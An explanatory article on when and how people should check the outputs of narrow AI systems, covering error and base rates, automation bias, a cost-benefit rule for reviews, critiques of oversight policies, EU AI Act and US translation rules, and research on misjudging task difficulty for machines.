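# Human oversight of narrow AI systems: when to check the output, why task difficulty is misjudged, and how to make checks work

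## Narrow AI systems, their errors and the people who check them

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one bounded task, taking a defined kind of input and returning a defined kind of output. Such systems mark possible abnormalities on X-rays, turn recorded speech into text, or decide whether to renew a patient's prescription. All of them are sometimes wrong, and the usual precaution is to have a person check their output. Checking takes time and money, and it helps only if the person notices the mistakes.

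The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, keeps a database of those that use AI, which shows how common these systems have become in medicine. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) counts the devices up to December 2025. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a higher total for September 2026, with more devices in radiology than in any other field. Lunde also searched a trial registry and the medical literature for evidence on each device. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A hospital deciding how closely to monitor one of the other devices can therefore find little evidence of how its mistakes affect patients.

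### What makes a system narrow

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines narrow AI as AI "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem". General AI, by contrast, handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily.

Other definitions depend on how developers built the system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task, and counts any system that runs on a general-purpose model as general-purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes a similar distinction, and treats a general model as general-purpose even after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task.

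The two approaches give different results for products like DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool, which the FDA cleared in September 2026. The tool is narrow in its task but general-purpose in its construction. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it detects suspected abnormalities and shows where they are on the image. It does this with a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many uses.

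The task is a better guide than the technology for anyone deciding about a human check. A bounded task involves answering the same kind of question thousands of times, so someone can compare the answers with the truth and count the errors. A chatbot that drafts wedding speeches and debugs code has no single useful error rate. People can count errors the same way whatever technology produced the answers, so for the purpose of checking, a general model confined to one job is a narrow AI system, and so is a program of hand-written rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similarly broad view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers automated decisions with or without AI.

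How a system is built still affects what kinds of mistakes to expect. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce new text or images) and warned that these devices may bring risks that traditional software and other AI devices do not. For example, a system that answers only "fracture" or "no fracture" can miss a fracture or report one that isn't there, but a system that writes a paragraph about the same image can also put the fracture in the wrong arm.

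*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different test, under which a system is narrow, however capable, if people have to rewrite its prompts or retrain its model when circumstances change. This makes practically every product now in use narrow, so the test is too broad to pick out systems with a countable error rate. But it does draw attention to the need for somebody to notice when a past error rate may no longer hold, such as after a hospital replaces its scanners.

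### Oversight and the human check

Checking a system's output is one part of human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate effort aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks" that arise when an AI system does a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. A reviewer who approves the wrong outputs along with the right ones therefore provides no effective oversight, regardless of the organisation's procedures. Because risks need only be mitigated "sufficiently", the definition leaves room for some errors to get through.

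In a human check, a person, called the reviewer, examines a system's output and has the power to change or stop it. Checks differ most in their timing. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 seminar talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg set out the main possibilities.

Approval means that a person checks each output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist reads and corrects a report that an AI system has drafted before releasing it. Specialists call this having a human in the loop. It is slow and expensive because every output has to wait for a person, but the reviewer has a chance to stop each error in time.

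In live monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches, ready to stop or override it. This person is called a human on the loop, and one example is the driver of a partly self-driving car. The driver needs to act only when something goes wrong, but may have only seconds to recognise it.

Later review happens after the outputs have taken effect. The reviewer reads a sample of past cases or studies totals, such as the share of scans the system flagged each week. This may be too late for a patient whose scan was misread, though sometimes the hospital can still call the patient back. The reviewer can also find patterns that are invisible in any single case, such as a slow decline in accuracy or a higher error rate for one group of people.

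EDPS considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output does harm. Gaube and colleagues put more weight on combining checks. In their example, an AI system looks for acute bleeding on CT scans of the head. The radiologist on duty overrides a wrong output for the current patient. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the system's error rate over time as inputs, equipment or software change. A governance committee can then restrict the system to certain groups of patients. The combination makes sense because drift cannot be detected from one scan, and monitoring for it does not help the patient being treated now.

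### Three aims, in rising order of difficulty

Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues call handover, error detection and synergy.

Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Someone or something must notice that the limit is near. EDPS warns against assuming that the system will do this, because even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers built in a way to pass the case to a person. A system can also fail without registering any uncertainty. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, so it had no basis for alerting the driver.

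In error detection, the reviewer has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The natural measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects.

Synergy requires more. The reviewer must correct enough wrong outputs, and leave enough right ones alone, that the person and system together do better than either would separately. A high catch rate does not guarantee this. In an invented example, a system gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong and the reviewer catches 30 of them, a catch rate of 60%. If the reviewer also changes 40 right outputs into wrong ones, 60 errors remain, ten more than without the review. EDPS lists the belief that people and machines work better together as a flawed assumption about oversight.

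### Error rates and base rates

The error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong in the setting where people use it. For systems that look for something, such as a disease or a fraudulent claim, this figure is too coarse because it combines missed cases with false alarms, which have different consequences. Two other measures separate these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. The base rate, which is the share of true cases among everything the system examines, determines what both measures mean in practice.

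Take a system with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 89%, and let it screen 10,000 people of whom 1% are ill.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 97 | 1,089 | 1,186 |
| System clears the person | 3 | 8,811 | 8,814 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system finds 97 of the 100 ill people. It also raises 1,089 false alarms, because 11% of a very large healthy group is a large number. Of the 1,186 alarms, only 97 are right, or about 8%. The general formula is:

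share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the figures above, this is 0.0097 ÷ (0.0097 + 0.1089), or 0.082. Suppose the same system moves to a specialist clinic where 10% of patients are ill. Among 10,000 patients there, it finds 970 of the ill and raises 990 false alarms, so about half its alarms are right. A buyer who knows only the sensitivity and specificity cannot tell whether to expect about 8% or about half of the alarms to be right.

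The overall error rate can also mislead. In the table, the system is wrong about 1,092 people, an error rate of nearly 11%. A worthless system that cleared everybody would be wrong about only the 100 ill people, an error rate of 1%.

All these figures also depend on knowing who was really ill. Testers score a system against a set of answers called the ground truth, which ISO/IEC note need not match the real world. If the doctors who labelled the test scans missed a tumour and the system finds it, the testers count that as an error.

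In the table, a reviewer who reads only the alarms would see about eleven false ones for each true one and would miss the three people the system wrongly cleared. To find them, the reviewer would have to go through another 8,814 cases.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. Experimenters have measured it in radiologists, among others. Earlier, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the problem lies in the job itself, writing mainly about operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. In her account, engineers automate because they think the human operator is unreliable and inefficient, but they leave the same operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate, and to watch the machine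 and step in when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth around the target. After a long time watching a machine do the work, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. When operators have to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process also declines without practice, because people readily recall what they use often and learn a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

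Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Looking for three missed patients among 8,814 cleared ones is close to that kind of work. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

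Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that the plant's owners install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, no one can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and a person can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should override the computer's.

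The paper suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. It also suggests that designers make automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until operators can no longer control it. These measures are expensive, and the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

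Bainbridge's argument drew on other people's studies of continuous processes, and some parts of it fit narrow AI systems better than others. A plant operator needs a feel for what the process has been doing, and manual operators might arrive up to half an hour early to get it, whereas a radiologist can start afresh with each scan. The concern about losing practice applies more directly. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a central dilemma of AI oversight, and their evidence includes a 2025 observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI during colonoscopies. The reviewer's task is truly impossible only if they have no evidence beyond what the system received. A doctor who has examined the patient has extra evidence, and a benefits clerk can get it by telephoning the applicant.

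## Deciding whether an output must be checked

A reviewer with good evidence still takes time, misses some errors and occasionally spoils an output that was right. A human check is worth having when it prevents more harm than it costs, and the costs include the reviewer's own mistakes. On average, for each output, that means checking when:

error rate × catch rate × harm of a wrong output > cost of the check + share of correct outputs × false-correction rate × harm of a false correction

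The left side is the harm that the check prevents. The reviewer catches some of the wrong outputs, which avoids the harm they would have caused. On the right side, the organisation pays for every review, whether or not the output was wrong. The right side also includes the harm from false corrections, where the reviewer changes a right output into a wrong one.

The rule compares checking an output with letting it take effect unchecked. It assumes that somebody has already made the separate decision to use the system. At that stage, a promise to check its outputs can make a bad system look acceptable.

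### The quantities in the rule

The error rate has to come from the setting where people use the system, so a vendor's figure from another hospital may not apply. For systems that look for something, the rule works best when applied separately to alarms and clearances. In the screening example above, only 3 of the 8,814 clearances were wrong, or about 0.03%. Suppose a missed illness does $50,000 of harm and a reviewer would catch 60% of the missed cases. Reviewing one clearance then prevents about $10 of harm on average, which is less than the $20 the review costs. If a missed illness does $1 million of harm, the same review prevents about $200 of harm.

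An error counts towards the catch rate only if the reviewer corrects it. Errors that the reviewer replaces with another wrong answer, or notices but has no authority to change, do not count. Assuming a catch rate of 100% leads people to conclude too often that a check is worthwhile, and 100% is a poor guess when errors are rare, given the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited.

The harm of a wrong output is every bad consequence that a correct one would have avoided, including those for people outside the organisation. A hospital that counts only its own legal costs will check too little. Many people dislike putting a price on an injury. They can use another unit, such as days of illness, as long as they also express the reviewer's time in it.

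Multiplying the catch rate by the average harm can overestimate the harm a check prevents, because the errors reviewers catch may be less harmful than the ones they miss. Someone checking a medical transcript might fix every misspelt name but overlook a missing "no" in "no known allergies". The catch rate would be high, but the check would prevent very little harm. If errors differ this much, it is safer to calculate the left side separately for each kind of error and add the results.

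Checking mainly takes reviewers' time, but it also requires training and software, and it delays correct outputs as well as wrong ones. If a system flags a suspected brain haemorrhage, a ten-minute wait for review may matter more than the reviewer's wages.

The false-correction rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Even a tiny rate can matter, because most outputs of a good system are correct, which gives the reviewer many chances to spoil one. The harm from a false correction may differ greatly from the harm from the system's own errors. A reviewer who wrongly flags a healthy person's scan causes a second scan, while one who wrongly removes a flag may leave a cancer untreated.

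### A worked example

Suppose a wrong output does $50,000 of harm, whether the system or the reviewer caused it. The reviewer catches 60% of the system's errors, introduces errors into 0.1% of its correct outputs, and costs $20 per output. These figures are invented. The table compares two systems that differ only in their error rates.

| | Error rate 0.5% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented, per output | $150 | $30 |
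| Cost of the review | $20 | $20 |
| Harm from false corrections, per output | about $50 | about $50 |
| Net effect of the check, per output | gain of about $80 | loss of about $40 |
| Errors in 10,000 outputs, unchecked | 50 | 10 |
| Errors in 10,000 outputs, checked | about 30 | about 14 |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the check gains $150 and costs about $70. At 0.1%, it gains only $30 for the same cost. The last two rows show that, at the lower rate, the reviewer removes six errors from 10,000 outputs but adds about ten, so the check would do harm even if the reviewer were unpaid.

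Somewhere between the two error rates, the check just pays for itself. Setting the two sides of the rule equal, and writing the share of correct outputs as 1 − error rate, gives:

break-even error rate = (cost of the check + false-correction rate × harm of a false correction) ÷ (catch rate × harm of a wrong output + false-correction rate × harm of a false correction)

Here that is $70 ÷ $30,050, or about 0.23%, so the check is worthwhile for any system that is wrong more often than about once in 430 outputs. The next table changes one figure at a time and keeps the harm at $50,000.

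| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23% |
| Reviewer catches 30% of errors instead of 60% | 0.47% |
| Reviewer spoils 1% of correct outputs instead of 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Reviewer spoils no correct outputs | 0.07% |
| Review costs nothing | 0.17% |

Halving the catch rate doubles the break-even point, but a tenfold rise in false corrections multiplies it by seven. An organisation that has measured its system's error rate, but not how often its reviewers change outputs that were already correct, may therefore make the wrong decision about checking without realising it. The rule is also useful when the figures are rough. A team that knows only that its error rate is between 0.1% and 0.5% cannot yet decide whether to use this check, but it knows that it needs a more precise error rate.

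### Why a bounded task can still need a check

Narrow systems often do jobs that look routine but still need checking, because how well a system does a task is different from how much damage an error does. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six language models rate 609 tasks from computer occupations. The models scored how much time or money an expert would save by working with a language model, after allowing for the effort of checking it, and how much risk this would add. Health informatics specialists scored 3.71 out of 5 on savings and 3.58 on risk, while document management specialists scored 3.74 on savings but only 2.69 on risk. These scores illustrate why an estimate of savings cannot replace an estimate of risk. They are weak evidence about how dangerous either job is, because human experts verified only a subset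 of the ratings and nobody counted actual accidents.

Several features of a bounded task can raise the stakes enough to warrant a safeguard, but the best safeguard is not always a person reading every output.

The most obvious reason to check an output is that an error could do severe harm. If a wrong output can kill someone, the left side of the rule grows, and a check can be worthwhile even when errors are very rare. But this depends on false corrections being less harmful than wrong outputs. In the example above, the two do equal harm, and making both more severe barely lowers the break-even error rate. It never falls below 0.17%, because below that rate the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. If a wrong output instead does $1 million of harm and a false correction only $500, perhaps the price of an unnecessary follow-up test, the break-even rate drops to about one error in 29,000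 outputs. Checking every output then makes sense for almost any real system.

If an output could cause irreversible harm, any check has to come before it takes effect, because a later review cannot undo an amputation. Sometimes the organisation can make the step reversible instead, for example by holding a large payment for a day or requiring a second test before surgery. This may protect people better than a reviewer who looks at the same scan as the system.

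Errors that nobody would notice later do more harm, because nobody steps in to limit the damage. If a dictation system garbles a sentence, the doctor who dictated it will probably see the mistake on rereading the letter, and the harm is a minute's annoyance. When a screening system wrongly clears a patient, nothing in the hospital's records shows the mistake until the patient falls ill, possibly years later and at another hospital. Meanwhile, the first hospital may go on believing that its error rate is low. This is a strong reason to audit a sample of outputs against better evidence, such as a second test or the patient's later records. It is a reason to read every output only if the reviewer could see the error at the time and checking is justified under the rule once the full harm is included.

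Machines also repeat their mistakes more consistently than people do. A clerk who misreads one payslip will usually read the next one correctly, but a system that cannot handle one employer's payslips may misread all of them. Suppose a benefits office receives 400,000 claims a year, and 2,000 of them contain such a payslip. Checking every claim at $20 would cost $8 million. Checking a random 1% would cost $80,000 and include about 20 of the affected claims, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would notice about 12. That should be enough to reveal a pattern. Engineers could then fix the fault, and staff could reopen all 2,000 claims. Reviewers who look at each claim in isolation might correct the same mistake for months without noticing the pattern.

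Sampling finds a repeated fault only after it has affected some people, so it suits cases where the office can put the harm right. Introducing a system gradually limits how many people a new fault can reach, and being able to switch the system off quickly limits how long the fault lasts.

A low average error rate can be misleading when errors are concentrated in unusual inputs. Suppose 2% of the scans sent to a system come from an old type of scanner, and the system gets 10% of those wrong but only 0.1% of the others. Its overall error rate is about 0.3%. That is above the break-even point in the worked example, so under the rule, checking everything is better than checking nothing, with a gain of about $195,000 on 10,000 scans. Checking only the 200 unusual scans gains about $587,000, because the reviewer no longer spoils good outputs among the other 9,800. But this requires identifying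 the unusual inputs in advance. If nobody can, as the Tesla crash showed is possible, checking everything is still better than checking nothing.

Some people design unusual inputs to manipulate a system. Chawla and colleagues argue that this risk may persist or grow as models improve, even while ordinary mistakes become rarer. An error rate measured on honest insurance claims is a poor guide to how often the system will err on claims that a fraudster has designed to get through. A human check may help, as may limiting who can submit inputs and having staff test the system by trying to fool it.

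Finally, the harm may fall on people who cannot contest it. Someone whose benefits stop because a system misjudged their income usually knows their income better than the office does. If complaining is easy, claimants can get many errors corrected, though with some delay. But a claimant may not know that a system was involved, or may be too ill or too poor to appeal. Clear notices, free appeals and payments that continue during an appeal reduce the harm for people who can use them. For people who cannot, there is a good case for having a person check the decision before it takes effect. The office could check only refusals and reductions, since a claimant has no reason to appeal when paid correctly and in full.

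### The case against checking

The example showed that a reviewer can add more errors than they remove. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) made a broader argument against relying on reviewers. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objected that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem safe and shift the blame for the algorithms' failures onto junior staff.

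Some of the evidence for the first objection comes from US courts, where judges use risk scores when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. According to the research that Green reviewed, judges in several places frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which increased detention. If the recommendations were right, these overrides were false corrections, but that is hard to establish in an individual case because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The same research found that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to excuse.

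A wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates the second objection. Police arrested a Black man because of a clearly mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the people who used it, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The decision rule would strongly favour checking such a system's matches, since nearly all of them are false, but Green argues that the police should not have been using it at all. Green considers the leaders and vendors who chose the system more responsible than the detectives, and thinks no form of human oversight could have made that choice acceptable.

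This exposes a gap in the rule, which takes the system as given. An organisation may buy a worse system because it expects to check the output. Suppose it can choose between a system that is wrong 0.2% of the time, used without a check, and a cheaper one that is wrong 1% of the time, used with the reviewer from the worked example. After review, about 0.5% of the cheaper system's outputs would still be wrong, more than twice the better system's error rate. Checking the cheaper system is worthwhile, but buying it may still be a mistake.

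Courts can make similar mistakes. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

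Green still wants governments to oversee the algorithms they use. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human check works. The agency could start using the system only after public review and approval. If officials distrust an algorithm so much that they expect people to override it often, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

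People do sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Green cites an evaluation of a tool that helps child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. It found that staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Green also leaves open whether better-designed checks would help, and mentions promising results from asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

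Another reply to Green is that people can verify the work of many narrow systems. Someone checking a transcript can replay the recording, and someone checking a number read from a form can look at the form. Many of Green's examples are predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime. In these cases, the reviewer cannot look up the answer and may well predict worse than the algorithm. Green's reasons for pessimism about judges therefore apply less strongly to reviewers who can verify the output, although boredom and misplaced trust can affect them too.

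*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) cites Green and offers a more constructive answer, describing how to find out whether a particular check works. Reviewers could monitor a system for a set period while testers record whether the reviewers detect bad outputs, intervene when they should, and override the right outputs. This approach largely accepts the demand for evidence without ruling out reviewers in advance. Such tests are expensive. They require people with research skills, the results may not apply to another workplace, and the organisation may have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

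The first objection is about low catch rates and high false-correction rates, so testing can answer it for a given system. Testing does less to answer the second. Green argues that even reliable human oversight would weaken the accountability of the people who choose and introduce algorithms. False reassurance also occurs outside governments. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking. A partial remedy is to make a named manager answerable for the decision to use the system, while reviewers answer for individual outputs.

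### What expected value leaves out

The rule is based on harms and costs, but some objections to automated decisions are about neither. Someone refused a benefit may feel entitled to have a human consider their case, even if the human is no more accurate than the machine. Green cites research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

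Scholars disagree about how far this entitlement goes. Green draws on Huq, who doubted that a general right to a human decision is wise, and Binns, who argued that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. The two positions are compatible. Few patients would claim a right to have a human measure the width of a blood vessel on a scan. But deciding whether a parent's circumstances excuse a missed appointment at the benefits office requires a judgement about which circumstances ought to count.

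European data protection law already recognises such a claim. As Green sets out, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities have advised that the article still applies when human involvement is only a token gesture. Respecting the claim requires a person to consider the case rather than approve whatever appears on the screen, so it may take more of that person's time than a check for errors would. It may be right even where the expected-value calculation favours leaving the output unchecked.

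Many laws also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and who may lack the knowledge or means to ask.

Totals can also hide who is harmed. In the worked example, a system with an error rate of 0.1% falls below the break-even point for checking. But if all its errors affect a group that makes up 5% of the people it deals with, the error rate within that group is 2%, and a check for that group is clearly worthwhile. Doing the calculation separately for each group solves this problem, provided somebody thinks to do it. It does not settle whether it is fair to leave a few people at serious risk because protecting them would take a little money or time from everyone else.

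### Where the law decides

In some fields the law already requires human oversight, though it often leaves open how much. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in critical areas of education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

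Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to read every output. A company that sorts job applications with a high-risk system must make oversight possible, but it still has to decide whether having a person check each rejection or auditing a sample would protect applicants better.

Article 14(5) is stricter. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 84%, because a false match gets through only when both miss it. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to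 make the same mistakes, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. The second person may also reject a true match that the first confirmed.

The two-person requirement has a large exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. It does not apply to them where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, and the person affected may find it hard to contest the mistake. Systems exempt from the two separate confirmations must still meet the rest of Article 14.

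None of these duties is binding yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2026. The rules start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

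Some of those products may end up with lighter duties under the Act. The amendment (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects. A manufacturer planning a check for 2028 may therefore not know until then which rules apply.

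Even when the duties apply, it may be hard to tell whether a check meets them. Langer and colleagues contrast the practical tests described above with checklists, which an auditor might use to confirm that staff have been trained and that a stop button exists. Checklists take little effort, but a reviewer could satisfy every item and still approve nearly all of the incorrect outputs. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete criteria, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Standards bodies are working on more detailed criteria.

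A US health rule is more specific about which outputs a person must review. The eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* applies to healthcare organisations that receive federal funding, among others. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

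These conditions fit the decision rule well. Errors do more harm in texts that are critical or must be accurate, and complex language makes errors more likely. The patient would also find it hard to notice a mistake, because they cannot easily compare the translation with the English original, and the doctor may be unable to read the translation. A translator can compare the two texts, which provides the kind of evidence that a judge looking at a risk score lacks.

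Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, explains that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chose not to require human review of every machine translation when it issued the rule in 2024. Nguyen, a lawyer, adds that many healthcare documents will probably meet at least one of the three conditions that require review anyway. A consent form for surgery almost certainly would, though an appointment reminder might not.

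In an emergency, the output can be used before it is checked. HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter explaining the rule, gives the example of an ambulance worker who has to treat a patient urgently and has no interpreter. The worker may use machine translation at once, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. Delaying treatment would do more harm here than most translation errors. When a machine translation needs no review, the letter advises organisations to warn patients that it may contain errors.

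The review requirement was still in the federal rules on 20 July 2026. A court had struck down the same regulation's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination based on national origin. On 23 July, HHS (2026) announced changes to its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, ending liability for policies that have unequal effects on different groups. Hospitals should therefore check the current text, enforcement policy and their state's law before relying on the translation rule. According to Nguyen, California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed, and a bill pending there in May 2026 would exclude unreviewed AI from the legal definition of a qualified translator.

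## Why people misjudge how hard a task is for a machine

The decision rule requires an error rate, and people who have not measured one have to guess. They often do this by asking how hard the task would be for a person. This works quite well for judging a new colleague, but it can make a task look easier or harder for a machine than it is. For example, people may assume that a system that can summarise a contract can also copy a date from a form.

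People tend to assume that what is easy or hard for them is also easy or hard for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*.

### How human projection works

Dreyfuss and Raux start with how people judge each other. An observer doesn't know how able someone is, but has a fair idea of how hard each task is. More able people succeed more often, and everyone succeeds less often on harder tasks. The observer watches someone attempt a task, revises their estimate of that person's ability, and uses it to predict how the person will do on other tasks.

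How much the estimate changes depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a hospital hires a radiologist who is equally likely to be strong or weak. In this invented example, a strong radiologist reads 98% of easy scans and 60% of hard ones correctly, while a weak one reads 85% and 20% correctly. The table shows what a careful observer should conclude about the radiologist from a single scan.

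| What the observer sees | Chance that the radiologist is strong | Expected success on easy scans | Expected success on hard scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 92% | 40% |
| A hard scan read correctly | 75% | 95% | 50% |
| An easy scan read correctly | 54% | 92% | 41% |
| A hard scan misread | 33% | 89% | 33% |
| An easy scan misread | 12% | 87% | 25% |

Reading a hard scan correctly is impressive because weak radiologists seldom manage it, while misreading an easy one is damning because strong radiologists almost never do. An observer learns less from success on an easy scan or failure on a hard one.

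This is a sensible way to judge people, and designers of school tests use similar models to estimate pupils' ability. The trouble starts when the observer applies it to a machine without knowing which tasks the machine finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the difficulty that the observer perceives as a mixture:

perceived difficulty for the machine = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the machine

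λ (lambda) is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. At 0, the observer correctly judges how hard each task is for the machine. At 1, the observer assumes each task is as hard for the machine as it is for people. An observer at 1 who sees a system read a hard scan correctly will expect it to get about 95% of easy scans right, as in the table. The system may misread a third of the easy scans, perhaps because they come from a portable scanner that its developers never tested it on.

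Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection may be reasonable, because most users know little about how a system works and what they know about people may be the best guide they have. In their mathematical model, λ, the degree of projection, rises as the observer's information about the machine gets worse. A buyer who has seen only a sales presentation would therefore project more than a clerk who has corrected the system's output for a year.

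### What happens when people predict a machine's results

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each one was for people by recording how many adults got it wrong. They then gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults, but it missed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard a question was for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

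One group of 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's success on individual questions, with small payments for accuracy. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and about 65% on the hardest. Their average prediction of 80% was close to ChatGPT's actual success rate, but ChatGPT missed a similar share of the easy and hard questions. If the participants had been planning a human check, they would have sent the reviewer to the hard questions and missed the errors on the easy ones.

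A separate group of 222 people predicted how well a randomly chosen person would answer the questions. As the questions got harder, their predictions fell about twice as steeply as the predictions about ChatGPT. People may project only part of human difficulty onto AI. The gap may also partly reflect a belief that machines are better at mathematics, since the participants who were most optimistic about other people made predictions much like those about ChatGPT.

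Participants also saw one of ChatGPT's answers and then revised their prediction for a different question. As the model implies, a success raised their expectations more when the question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy, but both effects were modest. For each additional ten percentage points of human difficulty, expectations rose about 1.6 points more after a success and fell about 0.8 points less after a failure.

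Projection can also distort decisions about where to use a system. In another experiment, people answered 78% of one set of questions correctly and 23% of a harder set, while the AI answered 66% of each. The best policy was to give the AI only the harder set. Participants first practised on 60 questions, choosing a person or the AI each time and seeing whether the choice succeeded. When the researchers introduced the AI as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and animated typing, 34% of participants gave it both sets and 55% found the best policy. When they described it as a black box, the figures were 15% and 73%.

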